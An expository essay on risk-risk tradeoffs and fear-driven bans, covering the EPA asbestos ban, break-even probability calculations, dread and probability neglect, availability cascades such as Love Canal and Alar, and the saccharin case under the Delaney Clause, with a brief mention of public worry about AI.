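# How fear of catastrophe can lead to bans that raise total risk, and what this means for AI policy

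## What it means for a ban to raise net risk

Governments have two broad ways to deal with a dangerous product or activity. A ban prohibits it, outright or in effect. A marginal measure allows it but gradually reduces the danger through exposure limits, inspections or better equipment. When a product is banned, people usually turn to another, which has dangers of its own. If those dangers are larger than the one the ban removed, the ban has raised total risk, even though it looked like the safer choice.

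In the 1980s, US agencies tried both a marginal measure and a ban to reduce the risk from asbestos, a fire-resistant mineral fibre whose dust can cause lung cancer and other fatal diseases. In 1983 and 1984 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates workplaces, worked on lowering the amount of dust that workers could breathe. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned almost all asbestos products, in three stages. It expected the ban to save between 148 and 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Companies challenged the ban, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, sent it back to the agency.

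The judges objected mostly to what the EPA had left out. Brakes and similar parts accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths that the agency expected to prevent. Industry argued that stricter workplace controls could cut exposure from these parts by up to ninety percent, but the EPA compared a ban only with no new rules and never estimated how many lives such controls would save. It also did not estimate the effect on road deaths. Older cars had brakes designed for asbestos, and engineers the EPA had commissioned reported that the substitutes might or might not be safe. The judges found it credible that worse brakes could kill more people than the asbestos would have.

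The court faulted the EPA for not checking whether the ban would raise the number of deaths, but did not find that it would have. The judges accepted that the EPA might be right about the substitutes, but thought its confidence amounted to an educated guess. They thought a ban looked reasonable for new cars, most of which already had asbestos-free brakes. Rothschild (2024) writes that after the EPA lost, the statute behind the ban was long considered a dead letter, which left the agency less able to act against chemicals that do serious harm.

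### Target risk, countervailing risk and net risk

The standard terms for this problem come from *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a collection of case studies on health and environmental policy. The target risk is the danger that a measure is meant to reduce, and a countervailing risk is a danger that the measure creates or increases. *The low‐carbon risk society* (Sovacool, 2024) gives the example of medicine for high blood pressure, where the target risk is a heart attack or stroke and the side effects are a countervailing risk. A measure raises net risk if the total expected harm from all the affected sources is greater with it than without it.

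A safety measure can create a dreadful countervailing risk and still lower net risk, as airbags did. *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener 1998) cites figures from the US road safety agency: by 1997, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 people and killed 19, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener 2020) describes how regulators later reduced the danger from both crashes and airbags by moving children to the rear seat and introducing airbags that adjust to the person in front of them.

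Three rules of bookkeeping matter here, and people on both sides of these arguments break them.

- Only the change counts. The EPA had estimated that plants making PVC, a plastic that competes with asbestos for water pipes, might cause up to twenty cancer deaths a year. The Fifth Circuit set that figure against the three or so lives that the asbestos pipe ban would save over thirteen years. But twenty was the toll of the PVC plants as a whole, and only the extra PVC that replaces asbestos pipe belongs in the comparison. (Strict controls, the same estimate suggested, might cut the twenty to one, so a regulator can apply marginal measures to the substitute as well.)
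- Good side effects count along with bad ones, and Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, accuse the field of ignoring them.
- Harm to health and loss of money are different entries. Some economists argue that costly rules kill people by making them poorer, a claim that Sunstein (1996), in *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, treats as controversial though several studies support it. Wiener keeps it apart from countervailing risk, because a measure that costs nothing can still do harm: a vaccination programme may save money and make a few people ill. Net risk covers the illness and leaves the bill to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

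### Four kinds of tradeoff

Graham and Wiener sort tradeoffs by whether the new danger is the same type as the old one and whether it falls on the same people. This gives four kinds of tradeoff, and the asbestos ban alone could have produced three of them. The example of the fourth kind, about food, is a hypothetical case from Sunstein.

| Kind | Type of danger | People at risk | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
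| Risk offset | Same | Same | Brake mechanics stop breathing asbestos and breathe another fibre that can also cause cancer |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | Shoppers give up a food that causes cancer and eat one that causes heart disease |
| Risk transfer | Same | Different | Workers making asbestos pipe get fewer cancers, and workers making PVC pipe get more |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Mechanics get fewer cancers, and more drivers die in crashes |

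These names can be confusing because writers use them differently. Rascoff and Revesz speak of a "substitution effect" whenever people switch products. For example, after the United States banned the sweetener cyclamate over cancer fears, Americans switched to saccharin, which researchers then linked to cancer as well. Graham and Wiener would call this an offset, since the same people faced the same type of danger. A "substitute" is whatever people use or do in place of the banned thing, and it can lead to any of the four types.

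Sorting the risks this way shows which judgments a regulator has to make. For an offset, the regulator only has to subtract the new risk from the reduction in the old one. For a substitution, the regulator needs some way to compare cancer with heart disease. A transfer raises a question of fairness that adding up the risks can't settle, as when early passenger airbags protected adults but endangered children. A transformation raises both problems, and the new danger often falls under another agency as well. The EPA, which dealt with chemicals, proposed to leave the safety of the new brakes to the road safety agency, which had not yet regulated them. One measure can produce several kinds at once. Sovacool examined solar energy, electric vehicles and home insulation and found all four kinds in each.

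### The accounting

A ban raises net risk when the harm it brings about exceeds the harm it removes. Two groups suffer the new harm: people who switch to a substitute, and people who go without. The harm removed also has two parts, the routine harm that the product does every year and the chance of a catastrophe multiplied by its size. Written out, a ban raises net risk when

(s₁ × h₁) + (s₂ × h₂) + … + W > R + (p × C)

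Here s₁ is the share of use that moves to the first substitute, and h₁ is the yearly harm that substitute would do if it took over all the use (its harm per unit times the number of units). Any further substitutes have their own s and h, defined the same way. W is the yearly harm to those who go without. R is the routine harm of the banned thing, p is the yearly chance of a catastrophe, and C is the number of people the catastrophe would kill.

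People tend to forget the harm a ban does by taking away something useful. Sunstein gives the example of drug approval, where screening that keeps out dangerous medicines also keeps useful ones from patients who may have nothing else. This harm is also the main reason bans exempt some uses, when forbidding them would do more harm than allowing them. The EPA, for example, left asbestos legal in rocket engines and battery separators because it knew of no adequate replacement.

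Suppose a product kills 10 people a year in routine ways and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill 10,000. The accident risk adds 10 expected deaths a year, for a total of 20. The government then bans the product, and four-fifths of its use moves to a substitute that would kill 40 people a year if it took over completely, so the substitute kills 32. The remaining fifth of the use stops, and going without kills 1 more person a year. The ban removes 20 expected deaths a year and adds 33, so net risk rises by 13 expected deaths a year.

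A marginal measure might have done better. If a safety rule halves the chance of the accident and changes nothing else, expected deaths fall from 20 to 15 a year. The product stays available, and a disaster remains possible.

All of this depends on p. The break-even probability is the chance of catastrophe above which a ban lowers net risk and below which it raises it. Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives

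p = (32 + 1 − 10) ÷ 10,000 = 0.0023

or about 1 in 435 a year. If the accident is likelier than that, the ban saves lives compared with doing nothing.

But doing nothing is rarely the only alternative to a ban, and the court criticized the EPA on this point. The ban lowers total risk more than the safety rule does only when the yearly chance of an accident exceeds about 1 in 217. That is twice the break-even probability, because the rule has already removed half of the accident risk. Between the break-even probability and 1 in 217, a ban is better than doing nothing but worse than the safety rule.

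| Yearly chance of the accident | Expected deaths, no new rule | Expected deaths, safety rule | Expected deaths, ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 15 | 33 |
| 1 in 300 | 43 | 27 | 33 |
| 1 in 100 | 110 | 60 | 33 |

At 1 in 300, an official who compares only the first and last columns will correctly conclude that the ban saves ten lives a year. But the ban results in six more deaths a year than the rule the official did not consider.

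Whether a ban raises net risk also depends on how many people switch to the substitute. If the other numbers stay the same, including the accident chance of 1 in 1,000, the ban lowers net risk once fewer than about 43 percent switch and the rest go without. So a ban is less likely to raise net risk when people can easily live without the product than when they need it every day, as they do electricity. The safety rule can also push people to the substitute by making the product more expensive. If a tenth of the use shifts, the rule saves only 2.5 lives a year instead of 5. Sunstein makes this point about nuclear power, where stricter safety rules raise the price and so favour coal.

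Usually nobody knows p, and a clean record does little to help estimate it, because fifty years without an accident would be unsurprising whether the ban is a good idea or a bad one. The probability of such a record is about 95 percent if the yearly chance of an accident is 1 in 1,000, 89 percent at the break-even of 1 in 435, and still about 60 percent at 1 in 100, where the ban is clearly right.

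Wiener argues that the common practice of assuming a high p to be safe can defeat its own purpose, because an exaggerated estimate of the target risk leads to stronger measures, which bring larger countervailing risks. In the example, an agency that assumes 1 in 300 when the true figure is 1 in 1,000 will believe that its ban saves ten lives a year, when it actually adds thirteen deaths. Overstating the harm of the substitute would bias the choice the other way, so an agency that wants the fewest deaths needs the best estimate of both risks.

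Someone may reasonably want more than the fewest deaths, however. Sunstein treats expected harm as a first approximation and then qualifies it, since people also care whether a danger is involuntary, potentially catastrophic, unfairly shared or a burden on future generations. The formula can take this in as a weight. In the example, a person who counts each death in the great accident as equal to 2.3 ordinary deaths will be indifferent between the ban and doing nothing. To prefer the ban to the safety rule, that person would need a weight above 4.6. I find it hard to call the lower figure irrational; a disaster that destroys a town does damage that a count of bodies leaves out. The weight does need a defence, though, and it should not slip in unannounced as an inflated probability. (Where the loss has no limit, as with human extinction, any chance at all exceeds the break-even and the formula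 stops being useful.)

The period over which deaths are counted can also distort an estimate of net risk. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, while brake failures can kill immediately, so even a successful asbestos ban might look like a failure in its early years. The EPA made the mistake of counting lives saved for only thirteen years and treating any later ones as an unquantified bonus. The Fifth Circuit pointed out that a worker who started at twenty would still be in danger more than thirty years after the agency stopped counting.

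### From alarm to harm

The formula shows when a ban does more harm than good. It does not explain why a government would choose such a ban. One explanation is fear, and it has four links:

1. A danger becomes salient, meaning that it comes readily to mind, whatever its actual size.
2. Alarm turns into a demand for zero risk.
3. The government answers with a ban, although marginal measures were available.
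4. The substitutes, together with going without, do more harm than the ban removes.

Each link needs its own evidence. For salience, the evidence is a jump in news coverage, worry or avoidance after an event, without a matching jump in the danger itself. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of Graham and Wiener's book, contrasts the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which stirred strong feelings, with coal smoke, which does well-documented harm but troubles far fewer people.

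A demand for zero risk is harder to establish, because a calm person would also want a ban if the chance of catastrophe were above the break-even. Evidence for it would have to show that people ignore the odds, either by turning down a large reduction in risk because some risk remains or by making the same demands when the estimated probability drops a hundredfold. This is called probability neglect, which means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while giving little weight to how likely it is.

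Showing that alarm produced the ban requires knowing the order of events, finding some record of what officials considered, and examining other possible causes. A government may have planned the ban for years, or a rival industry may have lobbied for it. Wiener attributes countervailing risks mainly to institutions that divide work so finely that nobody is responsible for the whole, an explanation that does not depend on fear. He compares these institutions to a hospital, where a specialist may prescribe a drug without knowing about an allergy that a colleague has already recorded. In a large study of hospitals in New York State, about 72 percent of injuries caused by medical care involved no error by a physician.

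The asbestos ban is a clear example of a regulator failing to weigh a tradeoff, but a poor example of a ban driven by fear. The EPA opened its inquiry in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies, held hearings and issued the rule ten years later. It aimed at something like zero risk because no level of exposure was known to be safe. A slow agency focused on one danger can adopt that aim without any public alarm.

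Evidence for the last link, that the substitutes did more harm, has to cover what people switched to, how much of the switch they would have made anyway, and how much harm each unit of the substitute did. The third item is often missing. Whipple's *Redistributing Risk* reports a complaint that the leading alternatives to the pesticide EDB might be no safer, and that researchers had studied them less. Showing that things got worse after the ban is also not enough. Wiener compares this to medicine, where a patient who declines after treatment may have declined because of the disease, and the sickest patients tend to get the riskiest treatments. Governments, likewise, may ban things when matters are already going badly.

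A bad outcome therefore cannot show that fear caused the ban, even when the ban certainly caused the outcome. Officials can reach a harmful ban calmly, through a mistaken estimate or a gap between agencies. They can also ban something out of fear and be right because the substitute happened to be safe. Anyone who works backwards from disasters will miss those lucky cases, and will find a frightening event in the history of almost any ban. Whipple concedes that nobody knows how often a ban leads people to something worse, and that many safety measures, perhaps most, work without any conspicuous shift of this kind.

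## Why rare disasters are feared more than common harms

People often fear a rare disaster more than an everyday danger that kills far more people. Psychologists have found several reasons, and the differences between them matter for policy. Some people overestimate the chance of a disaster, and better statistics might change their minds. Others know the chance is small but respond only to how terrible the outcome would be, so statistics will do little. Still others think a death in a disaster is worse than a death elsewhere, which is a value judgment they can hold even when they have accurate figures.

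### Dread and unfamiliarity

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues asked groups including students and members of the League of Women Voters to judge how risky 30 activities and technologies were. The groups also rated each one on qualities such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and whether it could kill many at once. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end on every quality. X-rays, which also expose people to radiation, got much milder ratings, and so did electricity from other sources.

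Slovic's group collected more than 50,000 individual ratings and ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which ratings rise and fall together. *Perception of risk* (1987), Slovic's summary of the work, focuses on two groups of qualities. Dread covers dangers that seem catastrophic, deadly, involuntary, unfair and hard to control. Unfamiliarity covers dangers that seem new, invisible, slow to show their effects and poorly understood. Nuclear power scored high on both. Dread had more to do with politics than unfamiliarity did. The more people dreaded something, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgments of risk mostly followed the number of deaths expected in a year.

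Dread and perceived risk are correlated, but people who already dislike nuclear power may call it both dreadful and risky for that reason alone. Ali Alhakami and Slovic found in 1994 that people who think a technology is risky also tend to think it has few benefits, and two larger experiments later confirmed the link for three technologies. A general feeling for or against the technology could produce both opinions. Someone who fears a product will therefore probably also underrate what people would lose if it were banned.

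### Judging by what comes to mind

Availability affects how likely a danger seems, as distinct from the dread it causes. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people who lack statistics judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Watching a house burn down will raise someone's estimate of the risk of fire more than reading about a fire in the newspaper.

Insurance purchases offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) reports that the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake, then falls steadily as memories fade. People on flood plains are also far less likely to buy insurance if there has been no recent flood. Part of the rise could be sensible, since a family whose street has just flooded has learned something about its flood risk. The decline is harder to defend, because the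 family should still know this ten years later.

People also tend to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. A sensible person with incomplete information would make the same errors, as Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1987) point out in *An Investigation of the Rationality of Consumer Valuations of Multiple Health Risks*, though many writers treat them as irrational. Someone who starts by guessing that all causes of death are about equally common, and then moves partway towards the true figures, will still put rare causes too high and common ones too low, even if no cause is more vivid than another. To blame availability, a researcher has to show that the errors follow vividness or recent news, as the lapsing insurance policies suggest they do.

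### Ignoring the odds

People can also know the odds and largely ignore them. To test this, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people to imagine an experiment that might end badly for them and to name the most they would pay to avoid taking part. The bad outcome was losing $20 for some people and a short, painful but harmless electric shock for others.

People offered a median of $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid a shock, they offered a median of $7 at 1 percent and $10 at 99 percent. If $10 is the right price for avoiding a nearly certain shock, a 1 percent chance should be worth about ten cents to avoid, and people offered seventy times that.

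One possible reason is that people can easily work out 1 percent of $20, but it is harder to know what 1 percent of a shock is worth. Another is that people were paying to avoid the worry. In an earlier experiment, people waiting for a shock had about the same heart rate whether its chance was 50 percent or 100 percent. If the waiting is unpleasant in itself, and equally unpleasant at any odds, paying $7 to avoid it is more reasonable than it seems.

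The evidence for the paper's wider theory has also weakened. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the work, by the Many Labs 2 project, and marks it as failed. That attempt repeated another of the paper's experiments, in which 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite movie star. When the prize was certain, 35 percent chose the kiss, and when there was a 1 percent chance of getting it, 70 percent did. In the replication, with 7,218 people, the figures were 51 and 47 percent. Many Labs 2 did not repeat the shock experiment, so its result still stands, but the kiss experiment no longer supports it.

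Sunstein tested the idea on a real regulatory problem, arsenic in drinking water. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk of either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000, and gave some of them a gruesome description of the cancer. With the plain description, the average amount rose from $71 for the smaller risk to $194 for the larger one. With the gruesome description, it rose from $133 to $241, a smaller proportional increase, though the difference between the increases was not statistically significant. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, report a clearer contrast among students later surveyed at Harvard Law School. Their average rose from $59 to $241 with the plain description, but only from $211 to $250 with the gruesome one. Some of the Harvard groups had as few as 13 students.

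Even the students who read the plain description paid at most about four times as much to eliminate a risk ten times as large. Other researchers have found even less sensitivity to the size of a risk. In one insurance study, each person saw only one of three risks (1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 10,000,000), and the average premium people offered was the same for all three. So there is good evidence that people handle small probabilities badly, and weaker evidence that fear makes this worse.

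### Paying extra for zero

People will also pay more to remove the last part of a risk than to remove an equal part earlier on. Viscusi, Magat and Huber interviewed more than 1,500 consumers, recruited at a shopping mall and a hardware store in Greensboro, North Carolina. Interviewers showed each person an invented brand of insect spray or toilet cleaner and said it caused two kinds of injury, each at a rate of 15 for every 10,000 bottles. They then asked how much more the person would pay for versions that reduced both rates to 10, to 5 and to zero. The table shows the average extra amount people would pay for each successive cut.

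| Cut in each injury rate, per 10,000 bottles | Insect spray, no young children | Insect spray, young children | Toilet cleaner, no young children | Toilet cleaner, young children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 10 | $1.04 | $1.84 | $0.65 | $0.99 |
| 10 to 5 | $0.34 | $0.54 | $0.19 | $0.24 |
| 5 to 0 | $2.41 | $5.71 | $0.83 | $0.99 |

Economic theory predicts that each further cut in risk will be worth a little less than the one before. The cut from 10 to 5 fits this prediction, but the cut from 5 to 0 does not. Insect spray buyers without young children paid seven times as much for the final cut as for the one before, and those with young children paid more than ten times as much. The risks were injuries such as poisonings and eye burns, not catastrophes, so people can want zero risk without dreading the harm.

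This preference makes some sense, because a buyer who knows that a product is completely safe can stop thinking about the danger. But the spray in the interviews carried no risk of these injuries, while a ban usually leaves some risk because the substitutes have risks of their own. Voters who want zero risk as much as these shoppers did may prefer a ban to a safety rule because the ban eliminates the target risk, even when the rule would result in fewer deaths.

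The interviewers also asked about a slightly more dangerous version of the product, with one more injury of each kind per 10,000 bottles. Between 62 and 77 percent of people said they would not buy it at any discount. Those who named a discount wanted, on average, at least six times as much per added injury as they would have paid per injury avoided. This may partly explain why a new technology that adds a small risk can meet more resistance than an old one that has carried a larger risk for decades.

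### Driving instead of flying

The experiments above asked people to imagine a choice, but Americans faced a real one after the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001. Many avoided flying, and some of them drove instead, which is much more dangerous for the same journey. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (Gigerenzer, 2004) compared US road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months of the previous five years and found about 350 more, according to the psychologist David Myers in *It's the Mundane Stuff That Kills*. Gigerenzer concluded that more people had died on the road because they avoided flying than had died as passengers on the four hijacked flights.

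The estimate depends heavily on the comparison. A five-year average doesn't account for whether road deaths were already rising or falling. Other researchers used the change in road deaths from the first eight months of 2000 to the first eight months of 2001, and estimated 1,018 extra deaths in the three months Gigerenzer studied, nearly three times his figure. Gigerenzer later estimated about 1,500 extra deaths over a full year, roughly six times the number who died on the planes.

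All of these figures are national totals. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents: An Example of the Ecological Fallacy?*, a critique of Gigerenzer's paper, examines whether he drew a conclusion about individuals from data on groups. The totals show that Americans flew less and died more often on the road, but not that the people in the extra crashes would otherwise have flown. In *9/11, Act II*, Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) addressed part of this objection by comparing regions. The rise in deaths varied widely between regions, and increases in driving best explained the variation. This makes it more likely that extra driving caused the deaths, though regional data still describe groups rather than individuals. Some people may also have switched to driving to avoid airport queues rather than out of fear. Sunstein and Zeckhauser mention that heavy airport security can push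 travellers onto the roads.

After the bombing of trains in Madrid on March 11, 2004, many Spaniards avoided trains. According to *Avoiding the Death Risk of Avoiding a Dread Risk*, highway deaths did not rise as they had in the United States after the September 11 attacks. Fear of an attack can evidently change how people travel without causing more deaths. The effect depends on how many people switch and how dangerous the alternative is.

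The driving deaths are an example of substitution without a ban. Travellers chose to drive because they hoped to avoid the danger of flying, and most of the added danger fell on them.

### Is dread a mistake?

Slovic thinks the public can reasonably care about consent, control and fairness, which a count of expected deaths leaves out. In his view, experts and the public are each rational in their own way and should respect each other's reasoning. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar, goes further and argues that fear can itself express a judgment about what matters. If he is right, officials who dismiss a fear because the statistics are reassuring may be overruling people's values when they think they are correcting a mistake.

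In *The Laws of Fear*, a review of Slovic's work, Sunstein (2001) concludes that sensible policy follows the statistical evidence, even when ordinary people disagree. In *Probability Neglect*, he accepts that governments should give extra weight to especially painful deaths and to risks that fall mainly on the poor. But he thinks such values explain only part of the gap between experts and the public. He argues that when people worry far more than experts about shark attacks, terrorism or nuclear power, they do so largely because they ignore how unlikely the harm is.

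The two explanations make different predictions. Someone who thinks a death from nuclear waste is five times as bad as an ordinary death should still worry about ten times as much when the risk is ten times as high. Peter Sandman and colleagues compared reactions to nuclear waste, which other people create, with reactions to radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in basements. Reactions to radon depended on the size of the risk, but reactions to nuclear waste were the same at 1 in 100,000 as at 1 in 1,000,000. Whether the danger came from waste or radon affected reactions about as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. It is hard to think of a principle of fairness that would justify counting a death from waste 4,000 times as heavily, and no fixed weight would explain why people reacted the same way to risks that differed tenfold.

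Distrust may justify the public's fears better than fairness does. Residents near a waste site may disregard the official probability because they don't believe it. Sandman and colleagues found that the source of the trouble did little to reassure upset people, who were considerably more reassured when a trusted, neutral party compared the risk with others. For a new technology, there may also be no good estimate of the risk. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein contrast car accidents, on which there are extensive statistics, with nuclear power and genetic engineering, which in 1981 were too new to have much of a record. Sunstein accepts that it may make sense to concentrate on the worst case when nobody can assign a probability. His argument is therefore more convincing for flying, with its long safety record, than for a technology that has barely been used.

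Even if dread deserves some weight, it has to count on both sides of the comparison. The objection that a nuclear plant's neighbours never agreed to the risk also applies to coal, because people downwind of a coal plant didn't agree to breathe its smoke.

### Dangers with no recent example

People who overreact to a vivid danger may ignore one they can't picture. In an insurance experiment Sunstein describes, people would pay little or nothing to cover risks below a certain level, but paid far more than the expected loss to cover risks above it. In another study, researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or 1 in 4 million, and 90 percent said they would not wear a seat belt. Two trips a day for 55 years would bring the total risk to about 1 in 100.

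A government can make a serious mistake by ignoring a tiny risk that one person could sensibly ignore. Sunstein gives the example of a 1 in 500,000 risk, which an individual might reasonably forget about, but which would be expected to harm about 400 people in a population of 200 million. A disaster that has never happened is even harder to take seriously, because nobody remembers one. Public calm about a danger is therefore not good evidence that the danger is small.

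Salience can explain why demands for action often come just after a disaster and fade later, even if the danger has hardly changed. That doesn't mean the demands are mistaken. When German opinion turned further against nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011, some people may have been reacting to the pictures, and others may have concluded that reactors were less safe than they had thought. The same two explanations are possible when an incident makes people more worried about AI. To tell them apart, researchers would have to see whether demands change when the probability of harm changes, or when people learn about the dangers of whatever would replace the technology.

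Salience also can't explain why a government chooses one response over another. After the September 11 attacks, many Americans were frightened enough to stop flying, but the government's lasting response was to tighten airport security and allow flights to continue.

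## Why governments ban instead of tightening

A frightened public wants its government to act, and the government can respond by tightening safety rules or by imposing a ban. Its choice depends partly on who would take the blame for another accident and partly on what the law allows officials to consider. The size of the danger may have little effect on the choice.

### How alarm spreads

Psychology explains why one person overrates a vivid danger, and Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, try to explain why millions of people do so at once. In an availability cascade, people find a claim more believable because they hear it often, and then repeat it. Some repeat it because they know little and assume that others know more, while others privately doubt it but go along to avoid disapproval. Activists, companies or officials can set off a cascade on purpose,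 and Kuran and Sunstein call them availability entrepreneurs.

Their main example is Love Canal, a disused waterway in Niagara Falls, New York, where a chemical company dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste between 1942 and 1953. Families later settled beside it. After heavy rain in 1976, the canal overflowed, and the local newspaper began reporting residents' fears. In 1978 Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, read the stories and went door to door organizing protests. Her neighbours struggled to understand the health department's figures, so they relied on one another. That August the state health commissioner declared an emergency, President Carter declared a federal one, and the governor, who was in a close race for re-election, agreed to move 239 families.

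Some scientists soon concluded that officials had overstated the danger, but anyone who questioned the alarming health data risked being called part of a cover-up. In May 1980 newspapers reported a leaked study, not yet reviewed by other scientists, that had found chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents. Residents then held two EPA officials hostage, and the next day Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families. Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion to clean up waste sites.

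Kuran and Sunstein treat all this as a costly mistake, since nobody had proved that the waste put residents at significant risk. Later research supports them on cancer. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) followed 5,052 people and found 304 cancers, about 5 percent fewer than state rates predicted. Bladder and kidney cancers were more common than expected, but there were so few cases that chance could explain the excess. The evidence on births is more worrying. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin and colleagues, 2011) found significantly more premature births among children born there before the relocation. *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) studied waste sites in five large states and found that living close to one before its clean-up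 was associated with a 20 to 25 percent higher risk of birth defects.

Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, adds that nobody measured exposure before 1978 and that the residents were still fairly young when researchers stopped counting deaths. Many residents probably feared the wrong illness, but these gaps in the evidence make "false alarm" too strong. Kuran and Sunstein's argument doesn't depend on the alarm being false, because a true belief can spread in the same way as a false one. They also accept that campaigns like Gibbs's often do good by drawing attention to a neglected problem.

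Their remedy of shielding civil servants from public pressure is more controversial. In *Fear of Democracy*, a critique of Sunstein's work on risk, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue that rules about risk also take sides between cultural outlooks. They want procedures that keep those rules responsive to the public.

### Apples and aeroplanes

The alarm over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer and improve their colour, did take it off the market. In February 1989 the television programme *60 Minutes* called Alar the most potent cause of cancer in the food supply. It was relying on the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, which estimated that about 1 in 4,200 exposed preschool children would get cancer. The EPA's figure was 1 in 111,000, and by the time it lowered that to 1 in 250,000, schools had stopped serving apples.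 The growers asked the manufacturer, Uniroyal, to withdraw Alar, and it stopped selling it in the United States within the year.

Kuran and Sunstein present the alarm over Alar as another harmful cascade. The journalist Elliott Negin disagrees in *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real*, pointing out that the EPA had to consider benefits as well as risks and still decided in late 1989 that long-term exposure was unacceptable. I think both are partly right. Parents who poured apple juice down the drain were overreacting, but redder apples did not justify even a small cancer risk to children.

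Kuran and Sunstein suggest that the substitutes might be dangerous and that higher prices might lead people to eat fewer apples, but they estimate neither effect, so they don't show that the withdrawal raised net risk. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months, but the Los Angeles Times (1994) later reported record apple crops and sales.

The same process can lead to tighter rules instead of a ban. When TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996 and killed all 230 people on board, rumours of terrorism spread, although no evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile. A White House commission proposed new safeguards within 45 days, and President Clinton soon signed most of them into law, at an estimated annual cost to taxpayers of $400 million, but planes kept flying. Cascades can explain the hurry in both cases, but the outcomes probably differed more because of how much people would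 have missed the product. Millions of Americans needed to fly, while hardly anyone outside the apple business had a use for Alar.

### Who gets the blame

Officials can expect blame for allowing a dangerous product, because its victims can be identified and their families can testify. If they keep a useful product off the market, they rarely hear from the people it would have helped, since most of them never learn that it existed.

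Thalidomide shows why a government might want cautious officials. Doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and about 10,000 babies were born with deformities and internal injuries. Fraiberg and Trebilcock use the case in *Risk Regulation* to argue for controls before a product goes on sale, because a court can award money only after the harm and no sum makes up for it. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking the company for more evidence, and the FDA had still not approved the drug when its dangers became known. President Kennedy gave her a medal for her work on the case.

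Women who couldn't get thalidomide lost only a remedy for nausea, but delaying other drugs can lead to deaths. Suppose a new heart drug would save 500 people a year, but has a 1-in-50 chance of a hidden defect that would kill 10,000. Two more years of tests would detect the defect. The tests would save an expected 200 lives, but 1,000 people would die waiting for the drug. An official who would be blamed only for deaths from the defect still has a strong reason to order the tests.

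Huber (1983), in *Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation*, complained that Americans often got uniquely useful medicines years after patients in other countries. He did not estimate how many deaths these delays caused, and a fair estimate would have to subtract the people whom delay saved from bad drugs. Regulators also face more equal blame for delaying good drugs and for approving bad ones when patients know what they are missing. In 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental treatments.

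The unequal blame that encourages officials to delay approvals also encourages them to ban products rather than tighten the rules. If they leave a product on sale under tighter rules, they share the blame for the next accident. After a ban, any harm comes from the substitute and may be another agency's responsibility, as brake failures would have been after the asbestos ban.

### Laws that demand zero

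Some laws require a ban, so officials can't choose to tighten limits instead. In 1958 Congress required FDA approval for new food additives. Under the law's Delaney Clause, named after Representative James Delaney, who had led hearings on chemicals in food, no additive counts as safe if it causes cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose.

Public anxiety played a part in the Delaney Clause's ban on cancer-causing food additives. Merrill, formerly the FDA's chief lawyer, recounts in *Regulating Carcinogens in Food* (1978) that the department in charge of the agency thought the clause redundant, because the general safety test already covered cancer, but dropped its objection in case the wording would calm people's fears. There was also a scientific case for the ban. In 1960 the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, told Congress that nobody knew how to set a safe dose for a substance that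 causes cancer.

In March 1977 the FDA announced that the law required it to ban saccharin, because a Canadian study had found that the sweetener caused cancer in rats. Saccharin was the only calorie-free sweetener then legal in American food. The agency estimated that one diet drink a day added between zero and 4 cases of bladder cancer per 10,000 people. Yet it allowed some aflatoxin, a poison that mould produces, in foods such as peanut butter, and estimated the cancer risk from it at 24 to 110 per 10,000. A different part of the law let the FDA set a tolerable level for aflatoxin because it was an unavoidable contaminant.

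Dieters were furious. Late in 1977 Congress kept saccharin on sale by barring the FDA from acting against it for eighteen months. Congress also ordered studies of the sweetener and of food safety law, and required a warning label.

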